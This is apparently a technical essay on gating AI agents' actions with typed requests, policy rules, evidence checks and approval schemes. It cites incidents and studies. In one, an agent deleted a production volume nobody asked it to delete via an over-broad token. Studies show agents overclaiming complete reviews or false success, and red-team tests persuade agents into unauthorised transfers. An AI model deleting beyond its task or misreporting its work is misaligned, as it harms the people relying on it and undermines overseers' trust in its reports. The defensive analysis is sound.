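Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that it did offer tokens limited to a single project, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed. On either account, the token had more access than the principle of "least privilege" allows, which NIST applies to users and to processes acting on their behalf.

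Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours before erasing them, but its API, which programs use to send commands, erased them immediately. The agent used the API and so bypassed the delay, much as an agent with a command line can bypass a gate that covers only its listed tools. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) records that API deletions now have the same 48-hour delay because of this incident. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups.

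The new delay does not require any evidence in advance, so an agent with the same token could still start the deletion. The missing evidence matters less, though, because every deletion now has a plan for undoing it. That should work well for a database that customers use all day, because they will complain within minutes. It may not save an archive that somebody opens once a quarter, because the delay could end before anyone notices the deletion.

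Amazon's incidents are harder to classify. In December 2025, a disruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending. According to The Stack, an employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon blames a role with the wrong permissions, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Both accounts may be right, since an agent can act unsupervised under permissions that are too broad.

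In a separate outage at Amazon's online shop, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the outage to systems that let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. The engineer's involvement would have satisfied a rule that required only a human between the AI tool and production, but the engineer did not notice that the information was out of date.

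Nobody can estimate from these cases how often agents damage live systems, because firms have little reason to publicise failures that customers never notice.

### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose a careful review takes 15 minutes and a team can spare four hours a day for reviewing. The team can then review 16 changes a day. If its agents submit 100 a day, 84 will be unreviewed by Monday evening and 420 by Friday evening.

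The team could review faster, but 100 changes in four hours leaves 2.4 minutes for each, and tired reviewers tend to approve whatever comes next. It could let the queue grow, but that causes the delay that DORA associates with large, risky releases. Test results from Monday may also be out of date by Friday, because other changes may have altered the system.

The remaining option is to send fewer changes to people, which in practice means turning more normal changes into standard ones. DORA already advised against treating all changes alike and recommended automatic analysis to flag risky ones for closer attention. It also wanted boards to work on the approval process instead of inspecting individual changes. With agents, much of the human judgement would go into deciding which classes of change are safe and what evidence shows that a change belongs to one.

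Abdelwahab suggests making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. An agent could then add an index once a program's checks pass, but would need a person's approval or have to wait before deleting a volume. Madden (2026), writing for the database-tool maker Prisma, goes further in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* and blames such deletions on the tools rather than the agents. The PocketOS case partly supports this argument, since a token with narrower permissions would have stopped the agent whatever it decided, but the agent also chose to delete something nobody had asked it to delete.

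Old procedures may not be safe at the speed agents work. Whoever approved the standard procedure for indexes probably expected a few new ones a month. Every index makes new orders slightly slower to record, because the database has to update the index as well as the table. An agent could add 30 in an afternoon, each with a successful test build, and slow the whole shop without breaking the procedure. The procedure therefore needs limits on the total, such as two new indexes a day and ten on any table, and a condition that stops further changes if orders start taking longer to record.

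Changes that pass their tests separately can also fail when combined. For example, one agent renames the email column while another writes a report that uses the old name. Each change passes its tests on a copy of the system that lacks the other, but the report fails once both are live. Some software teams avoid this by queueing approved changes and testing each one again on top of those ahead of it. This takes more computing time but no more review, and it catches the broken report as long as one of the tests runs it.

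## Describing the action and writing its rules

A program can approve a new database index without a reviewer because the change record includes the command, the table and the number of rows. An agent's other actions need similar records, so somebody has to decide which facts each request must contain and which rules apply to those facts.

### The fields of a request

Suppose a shop's support agent wants to refund a customer $120 for headphones that arrived broken. As a typed request, the refund might look like this:

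| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Operation | Refund a payment |
| Target | Order 58113 |
| Arguments | 120, USD |
| Purpose | "damaged" |
| Requesting party | The support agent, acting for Dana in customer service |
| Assumed state | Version 7 of the order, with nothing refunded yet |

Surapani and colleagues record the requesting party as a chain that runs from the person who asked, through the company operating the agent, to the agent and any agents it delegates to. If Dana may refund up to $50, a gate that checks only the agent's permissions could let her refund $120 by asking the agent to do it.

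The purpose should be a code from a fixed list. The code can then help select the right rule, such as one that requires a photograph of damaged goods. A free-text explanation would give the agent a chance to persuade any person or model that reads it.

The version number protects against changes the agent has not seen. If Dana's colleague refunds the order a minute after the agent reads it, the order moves to version 8, and the gate can reject a request that was based on version 7. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested a similar check on versions of the policy that agents were following. Agents working from a saved copy broke the current policy in 120 of 240 trials. When they reread the policy and a gate checked the version, none broke it, but only 83 of the 120 actions that the current policy authorised went through. A version check on an order could be too strict in the same way if correcting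 the customer's phone number also produced a new version, so it is better to track only the facts that the decision depends on.

An agent can also misdescribe its arguments, for instance by calling a private report a public summary. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) prevents this by having the agent refer to stored results by identifier. The gate looks up the content itself and records which tool produced it.

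### One action, one form

Agents can express the same action in many ways. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, gives three versions of one request:

- a plain English sentence that asks for a deployment of the payments service to production
- a tool call with "deploy" in the field "tool", "payments" in "service" and "prod" in "env"
- a tool call with "release" in the field "action", "payments" in "target" and "production" in "environment"

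A rule that requires approval when "tool" is "deploy" and "env" is "prod" misses a production deployment described in other words. An agent can get past this rule by accident, because a model's wording varies from one run to the next. An attacker could also try different wordings until one worked.

Faramesh, a gate that Fatmi's company builds, converts each request to a standard form before it applies any rule. It extracts the details that affect execution and discards the agent's explanations. It fills in default values, replaces synonyms with one agreed word and puts the fields in a fixed order. All three requests become "deploy", "payments", "production". Finally, Faramesh computes a digest of the standard form to identify the action in approvals and logs.

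The digest also prevents accidental repeats. In one of Fatmi's tests, 64 parallel workers submitted the same action a million times in total, and it never ran twice. However, a customer who returns two identical $20 cables needs two identical refunds. Each refund request then has to include something that distinguishes it from the other, such as an item number, or the rule has to permit a repeat.

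Requests must be compared carefully before they are treated as the same. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) offers a good test, which is that two outputs are the same action only if the software executing them would perform the same operation in that situation. At some companies, "release" means publishing software for customers to download, not deploying it. Fatmi's standard form also omits the software's version number. If the real tool accepted a version number, requests for versions 4.2 and 4.3 would have the same digest, and approval for one would cover the other.

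Standard data formats remove differences in formatting but not in wording. APort's *Open Agent Passport v1.0* signs decisions over JSON, a common text format for data, after rewriting it by a published scheme that standardises field order and number formatting. Two copies with their fields in a different order then match, but "prod" and "production" still don't, so somebody has to list such synonyms for every tool. It is probably easier to give the agent one tool for each operation and a fixed list of values to choose from.

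### A refund under the Open Agent Passport

In March 2026, *Before the Tool Call* introduced the Open Agent Passport, an open specification for checking tool calls. Each agent's passport is a signed record of its identity, the kinds of action it may take and its limits. The rules for each kind of action are in a "policy pack". The sample pack for refunds requires three fields: a number for the amount, and text for the currency and the reason code.

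Suppose the shop's passport allows refunds of up to $200, in US dollars only, for damaged or missing goods. The gate checks the headphones request in this order:

| Check | The $120 refund |
|---|---|
| Is the passport active? | Yes |
| Does it list refunds among the agent's permitted actions? | Yes |
| Is there a policy pack for refunds? | Yes |
| Does the passport have assurance level L2 or higher? | Yes, L2 |
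| Is the amount within the limit? | Yes, 120 is below 200 |
| Is the currency on the list? | Yes, USD |
| Is the reason code on the list? | Yes, "damaged" |
| Does the passport require approval? | No, so the gate allows the refund |

If a request fails any of the first seven checks, the gate denies it and returns a code that gives the reason. It also denies a request that has a missing field or text where a number belongs. The gate stops at the first failure, so a request for €250 is denied because the amount is too high, and the currency error is reported only if the agent tries again with a smaller amount. Under the specification, the request goes to a person if the passport requires approval, but the version of the software in the paper did not yet include this step. In a benchmark of 1,000 requests, the median check took 53 milliseconds.

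The assurance level measures how thoroughly somebody has verified the identity behind the passport, not how well the agent decides refunds. L1 requires a verified email address, L2 requires a verified GitHub account, and the highest levels require government identification or bank statements.

More importantly, the sample pack requires no evidence about the refund itself. The agent supplies the reason code, and the gate checks only that "damaged" is on the list, so the headphones may work, or the customer may never have bought them. A fuller admission rule would also require the original payment record and perhaps the warehouse's record of the return.

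APort, the company behind the system, tested it publicly by inviting people to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers, and offered $5,000 for beating the hardest level. On the easiest level, where the policy allowed transfers to anyone and set high limits, attackers succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 percent). On the hardest level, all 879 attempts failed.

Uchi Uchibeke, who wrote *Before the Tool Call*, founded APort, and the paper's comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Both levels used the same model and gate but differed in how strict the policy was, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of adding a gate. Participants also chose which level to attempt. According to the paper, the strict policy gave the agent no capabilities and a transfer limit of $0. That policy would also block every legitimate transfer, which is why Ciliberto and colleagues want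 tests to count completed tasks as well as violations.

The test still supports two narrower conclusions. The model was a weak defence by itself. On the easiest level, it declined to propose a transfer in only 202 of 788 attempts, and the gate allowed 581 of the 586 transfers the model proposed. On the hardest level, nobody got past the gate by persuasion.

### Who writes the rules

People write the Open Agent Passport's policy packs by hand, and its library had 21 when *Before the Tool Call* came out. The rules can only compare numbers and check whether a value is on a list, which keeps them easy to read and guarantees that every check finishes. But they cannot easily express a condition such as "the caller's manager approved, the account is in the same jurisdiction and the amount is below the 30-day average", as the paper acknowledges. Whoever writes the rules also has to update them as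 the business changes.

A language model can write the first draft of the rules. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, announced a service that turns plain English into Cedar, AWS's language for access rules. According to AWS, the service checks the draft against the tool definitions and uses automated reasoning to identify rules that are invalid, too permissive or too restrictive. The finished rules allow a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does.

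A person still has to review the draft. If a manager writes, "The agent may refund up to $200," the model might apply the limit to each refund when the manager meant each customer per month. Both rules are valid, and neither is obviously too permissive. The reviewer is more likely to notice the mistake from examples of what the draft allows, such as three $150 refunds to one customer in a week, than from Cedar code.

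Rules can also come from the user's own request. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a company's $500 cap on an agent's payments does not mean the agent may pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one service act on a user's account at another, typically grants permission for a type of action, such as making transfers, without fixing the amount or the recipient.

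Their system, PAuth, treats the user's task as permission for exactly the calls it requires. In their main example, the user asks the agent to pay off a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, but only if the balance is more than $1,000. PAuth then works as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the request, and the agent's software sends it to both banks. The signature prevents the agent from changing the text.
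2. Each bank's own language model translates the task into a short program, using a restricted form of the programming language Python. If the result breaks the restrictions after two retries, the bank authorises nothing automatically.
3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that affects each call the bank might receive. Chase gets a rule that allows a transfer to the user's Citi card for a quarter of the Citi balance, provided the balance is over $1,000.
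4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records both the number and the call that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides it by four and gets 300. The recipient also matches, so Chase makes the transfer.

If a malicious web page persuades the agent to transfer $301, or to pay someone called John, the call does not match the rule, so Chase asks the user. The agent cannot invent a higher balance either, because it cannot forge Citi's signature.

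Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in simulated services for banking, messaging, office work, travel and shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. When the tasks were fully specified, PAuth allowed all 100 without asking the user, and it stopped each of the 634 other calls to ask the user for permission. The test did not measure how often people would wrongly agree.

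With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question. The rest left out details or referred to information stored elsewhere. One read "check and update my rent payment", which the researchers revised to specify a new amount of 1,200. Real requests are often this vague. An agent can fill in the details, but the user then has to check the revised text carefully, because a compromised agent could insert the wrong amount or recipient.

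The translation worked well even though the main model, GPT-4.1, is now old. Two of the researchers found no errors in the rules for the 100 tasks. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistake would usually just cause an unnecessary question, because a faulty rule is unlikely to match an attacker's call by chance. This is plausible for a wrong account number but not for a missing condition. If Chase's model left out the $1,000 condition, a balance of $800 would lead to a $200 payment that the user did not want, without Chase asking first.

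PAuth captures what the user wants much more precisely than a general spending limit does. But the request contains only the conditions the user thought to mention. If an engineer writes "promote standby-2", a rule derived from that sentence would allow the promotion even if the old primary were still running, so the company still needs its own rule about fencing. Sharma and colleagues intend PAuth to work alongside a company's general policies, not to replace them.

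### What a typed request can miss

A typed request describes an action well only if the operation has predictable effects. A general tool for running shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, has unpredictable effects. A request might contain the operation "run command" and the argument "bash deploy.sh", both in the correct format, but the effect depends on the contents of deploy.sh, which the agent may have edited a minute earlier. *Before the Tool Call* cites a warning from the chipmaker NVIDIA that an application can no longer track what happens once it hands control to another program. It is safer to replace the general tool with specific ones, such as "deploy this version of this service", or to run the commands in an isolated environment where they can do little damage.

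The description of a specific tool can also be wrong. Shivakumar and colleagues tested a tool whose registered description omitted some of its effects, and their gate let through a deletion that the description did not mention.

An action can cause harm even when its values are within the limits. A $120 refund is a loss if it goes to a thief. The first version of the Open Agent Passport also checks each call separately, so ten refunds of $150 would pass the shop's checks even though a single refund of $1,500 would fail. A draft of the next version adds running totals to catch this.

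Thinking of every condition in advance is also hard. In another of Shivakumar and colleagues' examples, an agent has to send Alice the public parts of a private report, once. A rule that allows only public data to reach her would let the agent send unrelated public text. They therefore added a rule that the message must come from the function that removes private fields. The agent could still run an attacker's text through that function, send the result to Alice and use up its only permitted message. A third rule required the function's input to be the report itself, which closed this gap without blocking any of the six legitimate ways of doing the task.

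A company may also class a risky operation as minor, a mistake that He and Yu's guarantees do not cover. This mistake is easy to make if the classification depends only on the operation's name. For example, the operation "scale" can take a service from five running copies to four, which is usually routine, or to zero, which is not. The classification should therefore depend on the arguments too, and sometimes on the current state, because going from one copy to zero is as bad as going from five to zero.

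### Testing new rules on old requests

Once a gate has stored its requests in a standard form, a company can test new rules on those requests without executing any actions or rerunning the agent. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) calls the result a "decision diff", a list of the requests whose decision would change to allow, review or deny under the new rules.

Suppose the shop starts selling in Britain and adds pounds ("GBP") to the rule's list of currencies for refunds. When the shop replays last month's requests under the new rule, a refund of £190 changes from "deny" to "allow". The rule compares the number 190 with the limit of 200, but £190 is worth considerably more than $200. The shop can then set a separate limit for pounds before the new rule takes effect.

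Cloud companies already offer this kind of test for ordinary permissions. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* lists the access attempts from the past 90 days that would have a different result under a proposed policy. The command-line version replays the latest 1,000 log entries from that period (Google Cloud, *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*). A problem that arises only when the accounts close at year-end could easily be missing from those records, so a company should add rare and dangerous cases by hand.

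The replay also needs the facts as they were when the original decision was made. If it used today's record of the headphones order, it would find that the shop had already refunded the order and wrongly reject the old request. Fatmi's log entries therefore identify the state and the version of the rules behind each decision. A replay can use the old rules to show why the gate allowed an action, or the new rules to show what would change.

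Replay becomes less reliable after the first changed decision. An agent that receives a denial may try something else, so its later requests in the log may never have happened under the new rules. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) examined this using 241 changes that a gate had denied in tests with simulated attacks. When each was run separately on copies of the systems, 5 achieved a new goal for the attacker. Of the 241, 110 were the first changed decision in their session, and 4 of those achieved such a goal. Most of the denials therefore did not block an immediately successful attack, though some of the denied calls might have helped an attacker later.

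Another option is to run the new rules alongside the old ones on live requests, recording the new rules' decisions without enforcing them. AWS offers this as a "log only" mode. This covers kinds of request that are missing from the old logs, but the agent is still reacting to the old rules' decisions.

Some changes cause problems only over a sequence of actions. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent with two single-use permissions. The gate first tries the one for deleting file B, then the one for deleting file A. The agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The remaining one does not cover B, so the agent can no longer delete B after A. It can also delete A twice, which was impossible before. Testing each deletion separately, with both permissions unused, would reveal neither problem.

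Their software checks whether a change to the rules preserves every sequence of calls that previously worked. They tested it on 51 changes they had written themselves, and it approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. But a change can preserve every old task and still be unsafe. When they raised the limit on messages to Alice from one to two, every old task still worked, but the agent could now send her a second message. A company therefore needs a list of actions that the gate must always refuse, and should test every new set of rules against it.

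## What counts as evidence and who may supply it

To check whether a customer's headphones are broken, the gate needs a record from someone who has examined them and a way to decide whether that record is good enough.

Before a database promotion, it likewise needs evidence that the old primary is fenced. An evidence item for that fact might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim | The old primary, db-1, cannot accept changes |
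| Kind | Fencing record |
| Issuer | The company's fencing service |
| Scope | Server db-1 in prod-cluster-a |
| Time | 14:03:05 |
| Signature | The fencing service's, covering all the fields above |

The item has to pass five tests before it counts:

| Test | Something that would fail it |
|---|---|
| Is it the right kind of evidence? | A record that db-1 stopped answering, since an unreachable server may still be running |
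| Does the rule trust this issuer for this claim? | The agent's own note that it fenced db-1 |
| Is it about the right target? | A fencing record for db-1 in the rehearsal cluster |
| Is it fresh enough? | Yesterday's record, since somebody may have reconnected db-1 |
| Is it free of contradiction? | A log showing that db-1 accepted an order at 14:03:06 |

Genuine records often fail these tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) includes cases in which an agent's software tests really passed but did not support its report. One agent rebuilt a plugin and reported that it should start normally, but its test had used a stand-in for the real program, so the result was the wrong kind of evidence. Another passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded its code to the wrong branch, so the change under review did not include it.

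The company must specify the evidence in advance, or the agent can choose whichever query gives a favourable answer. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes EvidenceNet, a system for agents that manage computer networks. For each required observation, it fixes where to look, the exact query, what counts as success and how recent the result must be. Trusted software then runs the query. If an observation is missing or fails, EvidenceNet does not accept the agent's work as complete, even if a separate verifier recommends accepting it.

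*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a formula. For a set of requirements *M* and a set of evidence items *E*, its central part is

∀*r* ∈ *M* ∃*e* ∈ *E*: *e* addresses *r*, and *e* is valid, fresh and authentic.

This formula requires only one valid item of evidence per requirement. If a test fails nine times and passes once, the single pass is enough unless the definition of "valid" takes the failures into account. A gate therefore also needs the contradiction test and access to results the agent might omit. The full version of the formula also requires human approvals. Like any other record, an approval has a limited scope, so a manager's approval cannot turn a failed test into a pass.

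### The agent's own word

An agent that proposes an action has already concluded that the action is a good idea. Its statement that the conditions for authorising the action are met comes from the same reasoning, so a mistake in the proposal is likely to be in the statement too.

Agents also misreport their own work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, for instance to audit the security of a billing service. They used each agent's tool calls to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the final report was misleading. Most of the misleading reports claimed a complete review, and the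 rest did not mention the gap. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59 to 96 percent across models.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects the researchers planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which now have successors, so the exact rates may have changed.

A gate could try to allow for this by tracking how often an agent's claims are right, but this is difficult because the rate can differ between models. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. When the stronger agent claimed success, it was right 80.7 percent of the time, against 44.9 percent for the weaker one. A company would therefore have to measure the rate again whenever it changed models. The stronger agent also never admitted failure, although it failed 71 tasks, while the weaker one admitted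 failure 142 times.

An honest agent can also be wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. In one test, an agent submitted a product return, received a planted false success message, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six agents that worked from web page text declared almost every altered task complete, but 54 to 85 percent of those tasks had failed.

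The simplest way to handle an agent's claim is to record it but ignore it when deciding. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) does this in a memory system for agents. The software saves the agent's statement that it has finished, but only a separate checker's verdict can end the task.

The agent's explanation can still be useful if a program can compare it with facts from elsewhere. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, have the agent fill in a form that states the tool, the target, the size of the effect, the destination and the risk. The company's server then compares the answers with its own records. For a quantity such as the number of customer records to export, it requires

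actual amount ≤ declared amount ≤ permitted amount.

Suppose the user has asked for at most 100 records. An agent that declares 90 and exports 80 passes, but if it tries to export 5,000, the server denies the call because the request contradicts its declaration. The final decision is the strictest of those from ordinary permissions, the form and any other controls, so a false statement can never gain the agent extra authority. Declaring high uncertainty sends the request to review, but declaring low uncertainty has no effect.

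Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test cases, 96 of which contained a serious contradiction. The full check denied all 96, whereas a version that accepted any written justification let 60 through. Since the same rules determined both the software's decisions and the expected answers, this result shows that the software follows its rules but is little evidence of how well those rules would work in practice. The form may also add less safety than these numbers suggest. In a test based on banking tasks, all 12 attacks would have gone to review without the form because the tools were high-risk. The form changed those outcomes to "deny", which saves a reviewer's time and removes the chance of a mistaken approval.

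### What a signature proves

As with the signed build records in Kubernetes, the fencing service's signature does not make its statement true. If the service has a bug and reports every server as fenced, its signature on each false report will be genuine.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) separates several claims that people tend to confuse. One record may show that a file is unaltered, another that it existed by a certain time, and another where it came from or that someone approved it. None of these records shows whether the contents make sense.

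The writer of a record matters too. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, its policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the exact attachment. Three systems keep records:

| Record's writer | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Names a permission | Says the user confirmed in the chat window |
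| The permission server | A user approved that permission for this recipient and attachment | No permission |
| The mail gateway | Delivered four seconds after approval, with the same attachment | Delivered |

The first email complied, and the firm can show this from three separately written records. The second did not, if the permission server's log is complete. The user may well have clicked "confirm", but the only record of that click comes from the software that the approval was supposed to control. Zhao recommends that the gateway check the permission before delivering an email, which would turn this audit into an admission rule.

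Signatures and linked digests in the agent's log can reveal that someone changed an entry, but not that the agent never wrote one. To find missing entries, the firm has to compare the log with a record that the agent does not write, such as the gateway's list of deliveries.

Even separate logs may come from machines controlled by one compromised system. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes adding a signed report from a security chip about the software the machine was running. The chip then acts as another issuer, although its report covers the machine's state and cannot show that the action was wise. The paper's small experiment used a software imitation of the chip.

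### An agent that has to carry evidence

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, built a gate that ignores the agent's claims about the world. They studied agents that work from screenshots, web pages and documents, and whose misreadings can lead directly to actions. For example, an agent might misread an invoice, conclude that the payee is an approved supplier and propose the payment, even though no one gave it a malicious instruction.

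In this design, a description of each kind of action lists the facts that the action requires. Before allowing an email, for example, the gate needs evidence that the recipient is trusted, that the text reflects what the user asked for and that the attachment is allowed. Before allowing a click, it needs evidence that a button with the stated label exists at the position to be clicked, matches the task and comes from a safe source.

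Separate programs called verifiers supply the evidence. They examine the page's code, the text in an image of the page and the description that browsers provide for screen readers. They record each finding in a certificate with eight fields: type, value, location on the screen, source, verifier, confidence, time and trust label. A verifier may correctly read "Pay Vendor A" on a page and still label the words untrusted, because anybody could have put them there. The certificate is then evidence that the words appear on the page, but not that the user wants to pay Vendor A.

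The gate allows an action only if every required fact has a certificate with enough confidence and trust. If evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, it asks the user. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or if a required source is missing. Where the origin of information matters, at least one verifier must vouch for it and none may object.

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how often false or unsupported claims by the agent can lead to a wrongful "allow". This can happen in three ways: the action's description omits a necessary fact, the action gets around the gate, or a verifier accepts something false. The chance of a wrongful "allow" is therefore at most

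δ<sub>missing</sub> + δ<sub>bypass</sub> + Σ ε<sub>*p*</sub>,

where ε<sub>*p*</sub> is the chance that the verifiers wrongly accept fact *p*, and the sum covers the required facts that lack real support.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a missing requirement is 0.5 percent, the chance of a bypass is 0.1 percent, and two facts lack support, each with a 0.22 percent chance of false acceptance. The limit is

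0.5% + 0.1% + 0.22% + 0.22% = 1.04%.

The sum holds whether or not the errors are related. It is also higher than necessary, because the gate requires both facts and would have to accept two false certificates. The chance of that is at most 0.22 percent, so the true limit in this example is 0.82 percent. Most of that comes from the missing requirement, which better verifiers would not fix.

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate in several ways, and no unsafe action got through. Because the number of trials was limited, the true failure rate could still be above zero. The last column gives the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for that rate.

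| Test | Source of evidence | Unsafe actions allowed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the verifiers, after repairs | Real verifiers | 0 of 1,700 | 0.22% |
| Complete tasks | Real verifiers | 0 of 140 | 2.67% |
| Tasks in a live browser | Real verifiers | 0 of 85 | 4.3% |
| Replay of recorded proposals | Assumed to be correct | 0 of 4,805 | 0.08% |

The gate allowed all 60 harmless tasks among the 200 complete tasks. In the browser, it allowed 30 of 35 harmless actions and referred the other five to the user.

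In the hardest test, which attacked the verifiers, 15 percent of 1,500 attacks got past the gate before it was repaired. After four repairs, none of 1,700 did. Individual verifiers still accepted false evidence in about 24 percent of those attacks, but the gate blocked them because it also consulted other verifiers. The researchers designed the repairs after seeing how the earlier attacks worked, so the 0.22 percent bound on the success rate applies to the 17 kinds of attack they tested and may not hold for new ones. The bound also describes the whole gate, so using it in the formula as the error rate of a single verifier would be a mistake. In a separate test that assumed an attacker had already compromised the surrounding system, 428 of 600 attempts succeeded.

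The replay has the smallest bound but is the weakest evidence of safety in practice. It used 7,488 recorded tasks and assumed that every certificate was correct, so it tested only the gate's logic. It is more informative about which parts of the design are necessary. Every unsafe action went through when the agent could issue its own certificates, when the gate ignored the trust labels, or when the descriptions of actions omitted required facts.

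Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the gate with a reviewer model, GPT-5.4. Across five versions, it allowed between 79 and 99 percent of unsafe actions. The version that allowed the fewest unsafe actions approved only 71 percent of harmless ones. The comparison favours the gate because it received correct trust labels on these recorded tasks, while the model had to work out from the text what to trust. GPT-5.4 is also an older model, so the result is weak evidence about the reviewer models in current products.

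Someone still has to list the facts that each new tool requires. For 12 further tools, experts drew up 50 required facts, and GPT-5.4 tried to produce the same list from scratch. It found 46 percent of them under strict matching and 88 percent under looser matching, which also counts facts that the model worded or grouped differently. A round of simulated attacks raised the looser score to 96 percent, and expert sign-off raised it to 100 percent, with less than a minute of an expert's time per tool. The rise from 46 to 100 percent partly reflects the change in scoring. The final score means only that the list matched the experts' own, which may be incomplete.

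### When two checks count as one

Suppose a check accepts 5 percent of false claims, and the gate requires two such checks to agree. If their errors are independent, both checks accept only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of false claims. If a shared fault causes all their errors, both accept the same 5 percent, and the second check adds nothing.

Even a rare shared fault can make two checks fail together much more often. Suppose each check errs 5 percent of the time overall, and both rely on a component that fails 1 percent of the time and causes both to err when it does. If their other errors are independent, the checks fail together about 1.16 percent of the time, more than four times the 0.25 percent rate for fully independent checks.

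*Before Agents Act* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example with three ways to measure how far a standby lags behind. Two cost $0.01 each and use different monitoring tools, while the third costs $0.10 and queries the database directly. Both monitoring tools get their numbers through the same relay, which has stalled, so they report the same old reading even though they look independent. The cheapest acceptable pair is one $0.01 check and the direct query, for $0.11. To choose it, the gate needs a list of the components that each check depends on, and it cannot guard against a shared relay that nobody has listed.

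Repeating a check with the same model can repeat the same errors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a single run of one version of the GPT-5.4 reviewer allowed 85.5 percent of unsafe actions. A majority vote of five runs allowed 87.6 percent, so the errors were not independent. Combining different verifiers helps only if each is reasonably good. When the researchers paired two verifiers that had known, unrepaired weaknesses, all 100 attacks got through.

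Multiplying the error rates of three or more checks to find how often they all fail together requires the checks to be fully independent, not just independent in pairs. Zhang and colleagues assume only pairwise independence when they multiply the error rates of any number of verifiers, but three checks that are independent in pairs can still share a rare fault that makes them all fail. If each check fails 5 percent of the time, all three could fail together up to 0.25 percent of the time, compared with 0.0125 percent if they were fully independent.

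Extra checks also block more safe actions. If each of two independent checks wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims, requiring a claim to pass both wrongly rejects 9.75 percent. A company may accept that error rate for promoting a database, but probably not for every $20 refund.

### Two approvers and a time limit

People can also supply independent checks, as when two managers must approve a large payment. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for stating such requirements so that a program can check them. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. The task force lists the draft as an individual's submission, so it does not have the status of a standard.

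The draft's example covers a bank transfer. Shortened and with some fields reordered, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "requirement_id": "treasury-wire-evidence@7",
  "freshness_sec": { "policy-permit": 600, "ep-quorum": 300 },
  "role_constraints": [{
    "threshold": 2,
    "type": "distinct-subject-quorum",
    "component_type": "ep-human-authorization"
  }],
  "required_bindings": [{
    "to_type": "ep-quorum",
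    "from_type": "policy-permit",
    "relation": "permits"
  }],
  "expression": "ep-quorum AND policy-permit"
}
```

The last line requires an "ep-quorum", which records a group's approval, and a "policy-permit", which records that the company's rules permit the transfer. The approval must come from at least two different people and be no more than 300 seconds old. The permit may be up to 600 seconds old, and it must refer to this exact approval.

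The system that is about to make the transfer computes its own digest of the action and checks that every item of evidence refers to that action. An attacker therefore cannot combine an approval for one transfer with a permit for another. The company's own settings must specify what evidence is required, because an agent that could set the requirement would ask only for evidence it already had. An error at any point leaves the requirement unsatisfied.

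The permit must contain the approval's digest, so it always comes after the approval. The approval's five-minute limit therefore always runs out before the permit's ten-minute limit. If the managers' approval is complete at 14:57 and the permit is issued at 14:58, the evidence is valid at 15:00 but too old at 15:03.

The example requires two different approvers, but it does not prevent the requester from being one of them. Schrock leaves that restriction to a separate check by the system that makes the transfer, which also decides whether the amount and destination are acceptable. Meeting the evidence requirement is therefore not enough to authorise the transfer. Schrock also warns that valid signatures do not prove that the approvers understood what they signed or had the legal authority to approve it.

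### Gathering evidence before it expires

Evidence takes time and money to collect, and the first item may expire before the last arrives. He and Yu show this with an example of three checks for promoting a standby, where each piece of evidence starts to age when its check finishes.

| Check | Time needed | Evidence lasts | One after another | Planned backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the cluster | 1.2 s | 30 s | 0–1.2 s | 0–1.2 s |
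| Standby's lag | 1.2 s | 5 s | 1.2–2.4 s | 6.0–7.2 s |
| Old primary fenced | 6.0 s | 10 s | 2.4–8.4 s | 1.2–7.2 s |

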